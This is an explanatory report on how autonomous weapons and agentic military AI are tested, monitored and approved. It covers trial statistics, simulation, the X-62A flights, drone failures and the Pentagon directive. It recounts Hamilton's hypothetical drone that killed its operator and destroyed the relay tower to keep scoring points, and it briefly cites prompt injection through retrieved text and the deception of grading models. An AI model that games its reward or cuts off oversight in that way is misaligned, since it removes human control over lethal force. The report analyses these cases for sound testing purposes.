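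The overall figure depends on the mix of test conditions, as it did for the weapon that misses in snow. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines software that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by reweighting their results, but only if they knew the ratio.

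Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that statistical sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems, because the proportions of the different conditions they will meet are probably unknown, "even in the absence of an adversary". An army can't look up, for example, how often it will meet camouflaged tanks in the next war. The study was for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

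An adversary makes this worse by deliberately changing the conditions. The American Excalibur artillery shell is not an autonomous weapon, because it steers by GPS to coordinates a person has chosen, but Ukraine has unusually good figures for it. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes data on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August. According to The Japan Times (2024), the shells performed well until Russian forces adapted their jamming, and two commanders said Ukraine had stopped using them. Some hits probably went unconfirmed, but that is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

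The sample of nearly 3,000 firings was large enough for a precise estimate. But an average over the whole period would have greatly overstated the August hit rate, and no number of trials in January could have measured the effect of jamming that Russia had not yet developed. Testers can include jamming in their trials, but they have to guess how strong it will be, and they should stop relying on older results once the enemy changes its methods.

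The cause of a decline isn't always clear. Recent reports suggest that Patriot interceptors have become worse at stopping Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missile, possibly because new software lets the missile manoeuvre more as it approaches its target. *Iskander*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares this explanation with others but doesn't settle on one.

Software updates also violate the third condition, that the weapon stays the same. If a drone passes 2,995 trials and the developer then installs new software, those trials tested only the old version. A company that updated its drone every month and tested each version in full would need about 36,000 trials a year.

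Restarting a test after a repair can add few trials. Suppose a drone fails on trial 2,000 of a test that allows one failure. If testers leave the software alone, they need about 2,740 more trials without another failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the developer repairs the fault, they need 2,995 trials of the new version without a failure. That is about 255 more, and the drone no longer has the known fault. But repeated restarts also give a bad weapon more chances to pass. If ten successive versions all fail 1 time in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass 2,995 trials by luck.

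Some of the old evidence can still be used if the developer has good reason to believe a new version is no worse than the last. Salako and Zhao describe statistical methods based on such arguments. But in Shaya's radar experiment, an update that raised average accuracy made the software worse on ten types of vehicle, so the developer would have to make the argument for each type separately.

Richard and colleagues point out that an agentic system's stored memories, tools and standing instructions can all change while the model's version number stays the same. An official who relies on the version number would wrongly think the old test results still applied. Richard and colleagues recommend defining in advance when test evidence expires.

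### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In 1993, long before today's drones, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy of the software for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

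Testing can still take far too long when developers repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

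Butler and Finelli also examined systems in which several separately written programs vote on each answer. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if the programmers made similar mistakes, two programs might fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would then have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure, even though the real rate is more than 300 times the calculated one. They cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

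Their conclusion concerns software that must fail less than once in 10 million hours, so it doesn't mean that autonomous weapons are untestable. For a cheap drone, 2,995 trials are affordable. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability, which still allow many useful claims.

Testing cannot verify some weapon requirements. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the Pentagon fields systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. It accepts these analyses because nobody could run enough tests. An official could accept a similar analysis for an autonomous weapon, but engineers understand explosives much better than they understand large AI models.

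In 2016, RAND published a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and worked out how far the cars would have to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
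| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, reaching the first figure for deaths would take 12.5 years, and reaching the last would take about 500. Testing for injuries and crashes takes less driving because they are more common. Weapon testers can similarly measure wrong identifications, which happen more often than wrong attacks, but they then have to know how often a wrong identification leads to a wrong attack.

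The third row is the most relevant to deciding whether a new weapon should replace an old one. Suppose soldiers with the current weapon attack the wrong object in 1% of engagements, and the new weapon does so in 0.8%. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers would need about 12,400 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that the new weapon is better. They would need more if they didn't know the soldiers' error rate exactly, and armies rarely do. An official who demands proof of a small improvement may therefore wait a long time to deploy a weapon that is better.

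### What can reduce the number of trials

The 3/p rule does not account for what engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics lets them include it. Suppose an official believes that a weapon's software either is very good and fails 1 time in 100,000, or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail 1 time in 1,000. Each successful trial slightly raises the odds that the software is very good, so the number of trials needed depends on how confident the official was at the start.

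| Initial confidence that the software is very good | Trials without failure to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 20% | 4,373 |

Starting at 80% saves almost half of the 2,995 trials, while starting at 20% adds to them. The saving comes entirely from the initial figure. Engineers may be able to justify that figure with evidence from a similar weapon, but a hopeful manufacturer can assert it without any. A single failure would also raise the total for the official who started at 80% to about 6,220 trials, because the flawed software is 100 times more likely to fail.

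Salako and Zhao use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the software meets a given target, and then calculates the least favourable result consistent with that statement. They also warn that testing can be futile if the assessor has too little confidence beforehand, because further successful tests may eventually reduce confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the same idea to the chance that software will keep working without a failure.

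Testers can also need fewer trials if they know how performance varies. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives the example of a car tyre, which engineers can test at a few temperatures and on a few surfaces, then estimate how it will behave in between. This works only if they know which conditions matter, there aren't too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and they know in advance where it might change abruptly. Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems generally won't meet all these requirements. Shaya's radar networks, for example, became much less accurate at unfamiliar viewing angles.

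Computers can also run trials faster than real time. If software takes a tenth of a second to classify an image, it can classify 29,956 images in 50 minutes. But somebody has to supply that many independent images with correct labels, and the test measures only recognition, not how the drone flies or what its operator does.

Testers need even fewer simulated runs if they make rare dangers more common in the simulator and correct for it afterwards. Suppose an enemy decoy appears in 1 mission in 10,000, and the weapon attacks the wrong object in a tenth of those missions, so this failure occurs once in 100,000 missions. A tester can put the decoy in half of the simulated missions, which makes it 5,000 times as common as in reality. Each resulting failure then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 1,000 runs, about 50 failures would count as 0.01 of a failure, which matches the real rate of 1 in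 100,000.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. From about 3,500 simulated trips, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the program's developers then fixed it. Ordinary simulated driving would also have shown that the program was unsafe, since it crashed about every 330 miles. The method saves much more time on a system that rarely fails.

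The experiment also did not test perception, because the researchers gave the program the true position of every object around it. A weapons test designed this way would miss every case in which the software mistakes a harvester for a tank.

To make the traffic realistic, Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. An army has no such records of a future enemy. If the enemy in the example above used its decoy in 1 mission in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the weapon would fail 100 times as often as the tester had calculated, and further runs of the same simulator wouldn't reveal the mistake.

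## Choosing tests and reading their results

If a simulator makes enemy decoys too rare, running it more times won't correct the error, so testers need another kind of evidence. A weapons programme can draw on six kinds of evidence, listed here in roughly the order it would use them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes | Main cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A program never breaks a stated rule, whatever its input | The rule covers the danger and the input is true | Writing exact rules, and proving them again after changes | People take "proved" to mean "safe" |
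| Simulation | How a system acts in many situations, including rare ones | The simulator resembles the real world | Building the simulator and checking it against reality | Sensor data are too clean and enemies too simple |
| Monitor during use | The system stays within set limits | The monitor can measure what it limits | Missions stopped for no good reason | Errors inside the limits go unnoticed |
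| Live trials | Hardware and software work together outdoors | The test range resembles the place of use | Ranges, vehicles, crews and time | Trials are few, and often in good conditions |
| Attack by a hostile test team | A particular weakness exists | The team is as capable as the enemy | Scarce specialists | A weak team finds nothing |
| Operational testing | Ordinary crews can do the job with the weapon | The exercise resembles the war | Whole units for days or weeks | Causes are hard to separate |

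### Proving that software obeys a rule

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing. They first write the rule in a formal language. For example, a rule might allow the weapon to release its warhead only inside an authorised area, before a time limit, and if nobody has cancelled the attack. A proof tool then checks that no path through the program breaks the rule. The proof covers every possible input, whereas 2,995 successful trials don't rule out a failure in the next one.

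The proof covers only the program, though. If an enemy feeds the weapon a false GPS position, the software can run exactly as proved and still release the warhead three kilometres outside the area.

A proof also requires a rule that someone can state formally. Nobody has a formal definition of an ambulance in terms of pixels, so engineers can't prove that a camera-guided weapon will never attack one. Kapusta and colleagues note that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee what a modern machine learning model will do. For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues recommend proving only the outer limits of behaviour, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for a proof tool to check.

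### Simulation, and the drone that attacked its operator

Developers can use simulation to test behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a rule. They often train the system in the same simulator, so the tests can miss any shortcut the software learned from it, such as recognising trucks by their unrealistically sharp shadows. A second simulator, built by different people, may reveal the shortcut. Runs are cheap once the simulator exists, and most of the expense goes into checking that it matches reality.

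In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about what became the most famous simulation of an autonomous weapon, although it never took place. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack and sometimes refused. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

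News outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

Suppose a drone can attack ten missile sites worth 10 points each, its operator refuses four of the attacks, and it loses 50 points for killing the operator. Its score then depends on what it does when it receives no message from the operator.

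| Action | Score if silence counts as permission | Score if silence counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator | 50 | −50 |
| Destroy the tower | 100 | 0 |

Without the 50-point penalty, killing the operator would score 100 in the middle column, so training would favour it. With the penalty, destroying the tower is the best choice, as in Hamilton's story. But neither attack is worthwhile if the drone needs a "yes" before it fires. A designer could remove the incentive by changing how the drone treats silence, without adding a penalty for every object the operator depends on.

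A real result of this kind would have shown that a particular scoring rule, combined with a particular response to silence, rewards a drone for cutting off its operator. The developers would have learned something useful before anyone got hurt, but the result would not have shown that a real drone was likely to do the same. The simulator would have had to include the operator as an object the drone could locate and hit, whereas a real drone normally has no information about where its operator is. An official would also want to know how many training runs ended this way and whether the behaviour appeared in a different simulator.

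### Monitors that restrict a system during use

A monitor is a separate program that checks each command before the machine carries it out and blocks any that break a limit. It can be much simpler than the software that issues the commands, so engineers may be able to prove things about the monitor that they can't prove about a neural network. Richard and colleagues describe a version for agentic systems in which engineers verify a policy on permitted actions before deployment. During the mission, the monitor only has to compare each proposed action with that policy, which takes little computing.

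A monitor catches only the errors it can measure. Suppose a drone's software would choose 100 wrong targets over a campaign, 70 outside the authorised area and 30 inside it. A monitor that checks only position would stop the 70 but miss the 30. An official who heard that the monitored drone had never broken a limit might wrongly conclude that it had made no mistakes.

Designers also must decide what the machine should do after the monitor blocks a command. A test aircraft can hand control to a pilot, and a boat can stop its engines. A loitering munition running out of fuel has no equally safe option, because it has to come down somewhere.

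### The X-62A, from simulator to flight

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to test AI pilots. Its tests combined simulation, monitoring and live trials. Algorithms developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went from simulated dogfights to flying the real aircraft in less than three years, according to the agency's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that these algorithms and a parallel Air Force project together made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022.

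Less than a year after first installing AI on the aircraft, the team flew it in dogfights against a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. An official on the Air Force project told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was critical to test the AI programs in the air to check how live flight differed from the simulator. The aircraft's safety trip system, a kind of monitor, let the team update the programs and fly them again within hours.

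Changing software over a series of test flights is a good way to improve it, but doesn't produce a failure rate. The software changed over the 21 flights, so an official can't treat them as 21 trials of the final version.

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that agents trained to evade missiles had flown on the X-62A in more than 100 test points, which are planned conditions or manoeuvres. The announcement, quoted by The Aviationist (2026), called the transfer from simulation to flight "robust". To judge that claim, an official would need the agents' success rates for the same manoeuvres in the simulator and in flight. If the agents escaped 95% of missiles in the simulator but 70% in flight tests, the simulator would be a poor guide to performance in flight, even if the flights went well.

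In April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The agent's aircraft made 27 interceptions in eight flights. Even if every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, 27 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10.5% at 95% confidence. A parallel experiment tested updated constraints meant to keep an agent within limits set by the operator.

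The X-62A flights are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter and follow a sensor. They provide little evidence about whether it can choose whom to attack, because the testers had sent up the other aircraft themselves, and the agent didn't have to tell a bomber from an airliner. Live weapons trials often have the same limitation. Testers keep civilians off the range for safety, so the trials don't show whether the weapon would avoid hitting them.

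### Hostile test teams and ordinary crews

A hostile test team tries to make the weapon fail. It might jam the radio, paint patterns on a truck to confuse the classifier, or work out where the monitor's limits are and attack just inside them. One success proves that a weakness exists. But the team looks for the worst conditions on purpose, so fooling the weapon in 30 of 50 attempts doesn't mean the weapon will fail 60% of the time in war.

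Agentic systems give such a team more to attack. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models treated text they had retrieved as instructions. A test team could plant a false order in a message that the system is likely to read, to see whether the system obeys it. If the testers use another AI model to grade the results, an enemy may be able to deceive that model too. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grading model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

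Operational testing adds crews who didn't design the weapon and opponents who don't follow a script. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British reconnaissance and strike brigade, said the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin was harder than a scripted simulation because a trained opposing force could act freely (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, 2026). This realism also makes failures harder to explain. If a drone misses while its crew is tired, the temperature is 43°C and someone is jamming the signal, the testers may have to recreate each condition separately to find the cause.

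The Army reduces the cost of large exercises by combining real and simulated forces. At Fort Irwin, it linked live units with simulators operated by people and with units that existed only in a computer (U.S. Army, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, 2026). This lets a commander face a much larger enemy, but evidence from a simulated hit on a tank can be no more reliable than the simulator that produced it.

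### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. For Kapusta and colleagues, the main claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Engineers divide this into smaller claims that they can test. For a munition that searches a stretch of desert road for two hours, part of the case might look like this:

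| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should apply in use | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never attacks outside the authorised area | Proof of the monitor's rule | The fielded monitor runs the same code | A false GPS position |
| It marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless vehicles | Labelled images and live trials | The images match the traffic on this road | A new kind of vehicle, or snow |
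| Jamming can't shift its measured position by more than 50 metres | Attacks by a hostile test team | The team used equipment like the enemy's | A stronger jammer |
| Crews enter the right area | Operational testing | The test crews had normal training | Shorter training in wartime |

The third column is the argument, which Richard and colleagues consider the weak point for agentic systems. A programme can make a clear claim and collect plenty of evidence without explaining why results from the test range should hold on the battlefield.

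Setting out the case this way also reveals gaps between specialists' checks. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each group approves its part, but nobody checks whether a printed pattern could fool the robot's vision and make it move dangerously.

An assurance case can create false confidence if readers consider each claim separately. Suppose an official is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the table. If the doubts are unrelated, the official should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The first and third claims are also connected. Both depend on the munition's position being measured correctly, so one successful attack on its navigation would defeat both. The people who write the case usually want the programme to go ahead, so the approving official needs someone with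 no stake in it to look for such connections.

### Eight assumptions that agentic systems challenge

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts to find out what existing test methods assume. They identified eight assumptions and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them. Most of their examples are planning and coordination systems, not weapons, because they study command and control, meaning how commanders direct their forces.

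| Assumption | How an agentic system might break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The system chooses which sensors to consult |
| The system's connections to other equipment are fixed | An ally's system joins the network after the tests |
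| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Two headquarters enter the same problem and get different plans |
| Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | The system stores its own guesses and later treats them as observations |
| The goal stays the same during a mission | The system changes its priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has new intelligence or misread its orders |
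| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Three subagents make sound plans that assume different positions for the same forces |
| A human can supervise effectively | The system makes proposals faster than an officer can check them |

These problems are plausible, but Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred them from the properties of agentic systems and test methods, and that "no empirical testing has been conducted". They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. The abstract states without qualification that agentic properties weaken all eight assumptions, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

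Testers can still use the list to decide what to test. To check the assumption that results stay valid, for example, they could run the same 200 missions on a freshly installed system and on a copy with a month of stored memories. If the two behave alike, the assumption may be reasonable for that system. If they don't, the programme can clear the memory before each mission or repeat the tests more often. A system like Scout AI's Fury, which divides a mission between large and small models, would be good for testing the assumption about parts and wholes.

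Such tests need enough runs to distinguish a real effect from normal variation. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating several AI agents, for seven of which the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system is fit for one role in stated conditions, with a measured amount of variation and enforced limits on its most dangerous actions.

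### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

Most public results come from journalists rather than test reports, so they include more accidents than successes and rarely give the number of attempts. On 20 August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents involving the US Navy's autonomous speedboats. During a test off California in July, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

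A person with direct knowledge of the matter said both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying autonomy software. The Pentagon didn't comment on the cause, and the pause doesn't establish that L3Harris was to blame.

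The towing accident is a clear example of dangerous and unexpected behaviour by a machine, though it had nothing to do with choosing a target. The collision is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. If the second boat's sensors missed the stalled boat, engineers would need better obstacle detection. If its software detected the stalled boat but failed to steer away, they would need better steering. If the second boat was following a bad command, they would need a monitor that can override commands.

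The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed that another failure had occurred that May, when the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, creating a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen boats idled, so some of the 30 may have kept working. The Navy said that personnel had handled the exercise safely. But according to a routine follow-up report, Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added their own warnings.

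Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, objected that stopping was the correct response to a faulty command, according to TBPN Digest (2025). He may be right about each boat even if the sailors are right about the danger, because a single boat that stops in open water is usually safe, but a dozen or more that stop at once can block other ships. Testers who checked the stopping rule on only one boat would have recorded a success and missed this danger.

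### Anduril's failures and its reply

In November 2025, one of Anduril's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after an aircraft released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon after. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for this account. It also describes a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter drone, that spun out of control during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril said the spin was caused by a rotor problem that it had since fixed. The Daily Upside, summarising the Journal's report, also mentions a mechanical fault that damaged an uncrewed fighter jet's engine, and an interceptor drone that crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

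Anduril replied that the purpose of testing is to find faults. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company as admitting that "we do fail … a lot" and saying that the reported failures were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. In one Altius trial, routine checks at a separate site found a software issue that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later.

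This is a good reply for a weapon still in development. A programme that has no failures is probably testing only in easy conditions, and a crash on an empty range is much better than one over troops. Judging companies by their number of crashes would also penalise those that test most.

The reply is less convincing for products that Anduril has already sold for use. The company had described the Altius as battle-ready and sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, two years before the Florida crashes. An official would want to know whether the drones that crashed had the same hardware and software as those sent to Ukraine.

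Anduril's figures don't show how often its drones fail either. The company told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how many flights had failed, and Reuters couldn't find out. Thousands of tests across the whole company don't provide a failure rate for one drone. Anduril also said that a brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without it. That figure compares units with and without the drone, so it could be accurate even if the drone often crashed.

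The company's argument would be stronger with a record of each fault, its cause, the version that fixed it, and the results of repeating the same test. Testing is improving the product if old faults stop recurring and new ones become rarer. If the same kind of fault returns after each repair, the company is learning little from its failures.

### Fort Irwin, July 2026

From 20 to 29 July 2026, the US Army tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit at Fort Irwin, California. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports about 10,000 participants and gives the main purpose as validating a new command network, so the exercise was not mainly a test of autonomous weapons. The opposing force was an experienced American regiment that plays the enemy in training there.

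The best account of how the drones performed comes from soldiers interviewed in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). One said Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it flew too long. Other systems lost their connection behind desert ridges, and jamming spoiled the video until operators flew higher. Senior Army leaders said soldiers had to improvise ways to cool equipment, such as laying T-shirts dipped in ice over it. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was working on the drone's procedures, software and cooling.

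The Journal later published its own report on the exercise. According to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, the report describes an Anduril drone that had to land because of the heat. The crew of another company's drone waited for its battery to charge and then took ten more minutes to launch it, whereas Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of that size in less than a minute.

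These faults make the drones less reliable, but most of the faults are fairly predictable. Before the exercise, its director warned Breaking Defense (2026) that the terrain would put new stress on communications. A commander can work around the overheating by keeping flights short or launching at night.

Sorting the faults reported in 2025 and 2026 by cause shows how few involved unexpected decisions:

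| Reported event | Reported cause | Unexpected decision by software? |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt-M overheats | Heat | No |
| Slow launch at Fort Irwin | Battery charging and preparation | No |
| Drones lose contact behind ridges | Radio and terrain | No |
| Ghost X spins in Germany | Rotor | No |
| Two Altius drones crash in Florida | Not public | Unknown |
| Drone boats idle in May 2025 | Software rejected its inputs | Yes, though stopping was an automatic response |
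| Towed boat accelerates | Software and human error | Apparently, about movement |
| Boats collide in July 2025 | Software and human error | Unclear |

No row records an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target, but ten days without such an error is weak evidence about targeting software that the soldiers hardly used. The soldiers at Fort Irwin told DefenseScoop that they identified the targets and decided which to strike. The Journal also found that they flew the drones for limited periods and did not make full use of their autonomous functions.

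Some faults also remain unexplained. The Army kept suppliers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. This made the test more realistic, but it also made it harder for suppliers to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake. A soldier flying Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 drone reported a 30-second delay. The company called this "suspect" and said it had had very little time to train the operators. The Army's evaluators can check some such disputes by comparing soldiers' reports with data recorded by the equipment. The soldier may have misread the display if the logs show no delay, but better training won't remove a delay that was recorded.

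After the exercise, the Army prepared to field the command network more widely, according to Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment* (2026). The results may support that decision, but they don't support giving the drones more freedom to choose targets. To justify that, the Army would need trials in which the software chooses the targets and evaluators record every object it assesses, including those it correctly rejects.

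Radio faults make such trials more urgent. Some of the drones at Fort Irwin would return by themselves if they lost contact, which is cautious but abandons the mission. If ridges and jamming cut off one flight in five, commanders will want drones that can finish an attack alone. The software would then choose targets mainly where nobody can watch it, so testers would have to cut the link deliberately and retrieve the recordings afterwards.

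## Meeting the rules for approval, and for renewed approval after a change

If the Army let the drones at Fort Irwin finish an attack alone after losing their radio link, the drones would also need a different kind of approval. A drone whose operator picks every target can enter service through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. If the same drone can pick targets itself, even as a backup, three senior officials must approve it before development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

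These rules come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that also defines autonomous weapons for the American military. It lists requirements, some of which call for evidence about a weapon, while others only specify who has to sign. It doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the directive, told Breaking Defense the day it came out.

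### Which weapons need senior approval

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks each target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a mode that picks targets when the link fails | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
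| Supervised gun that protects a deployed drone boat from other drones | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel against objects |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no physical force, and only against objects |
| Munition that searches an area for enemy vehicles | Yes | No exemption fits |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on their intended use. Just Security points out that some of them are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A drone with software that can choose targets can therefore avoid the senior review, as long as its intended use doesn't include an autonomous mode.

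The directive limits the use of exemptions in two ways. It requires the Pentagon's purchasing rules to make a programme record its reasons for claiming an exemption, both before development and before fielding. Commanders in the field also need senior approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. But the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement about which category it belongs to. A working group drawn from across the Pentagon advises on that judgement when the service asks.

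An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

### From design to fielding

Suppose the Army wants the munition from the assurance case above, which searches a stretch of desert road for two hours and attacks the military vehicles it finds. No exemption applies, so the munition goes through both reviews.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
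|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement over the use of force | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards exist, and so does a system for monitoring changes in use |
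| Tests | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Formal development starts after engineers have settled a preliminary design, so at the first review officials mostly have drawings and plans to judge. The evidence comes later, before fielding, when they have to verify that the tests took place, what the tests assessed, and that someone will monitor the weapon in use. KJZZ reported that three of the ten project officials in the GAO survey could not say that their own projects would be monitored in use.

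Between the reviews, the munition goes through the tests that the directive requires for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. Testers attack its software as a hacker would. They check that its AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the strictness of this check depends on those requirements. They also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version of the directive required this too, and Ilachinski doubted that testers could do it.

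The requirement for quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a munition that has started attacking harvesters, but each correction also makes some earlier test results out of date.

### How much evidence is enough

The directive requires tests to be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could do more harm needs more evidence. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but contains no such threshold.

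Suppose the munition has completed 299 searches without attacking the wrong object, which rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. The officials could accept that for an empty road, or demand 2,995 searches because aid convoys sometimes use the road. Either decision would comply with the directive.

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is equally vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a gun at sea and a munition over a town need different standards.

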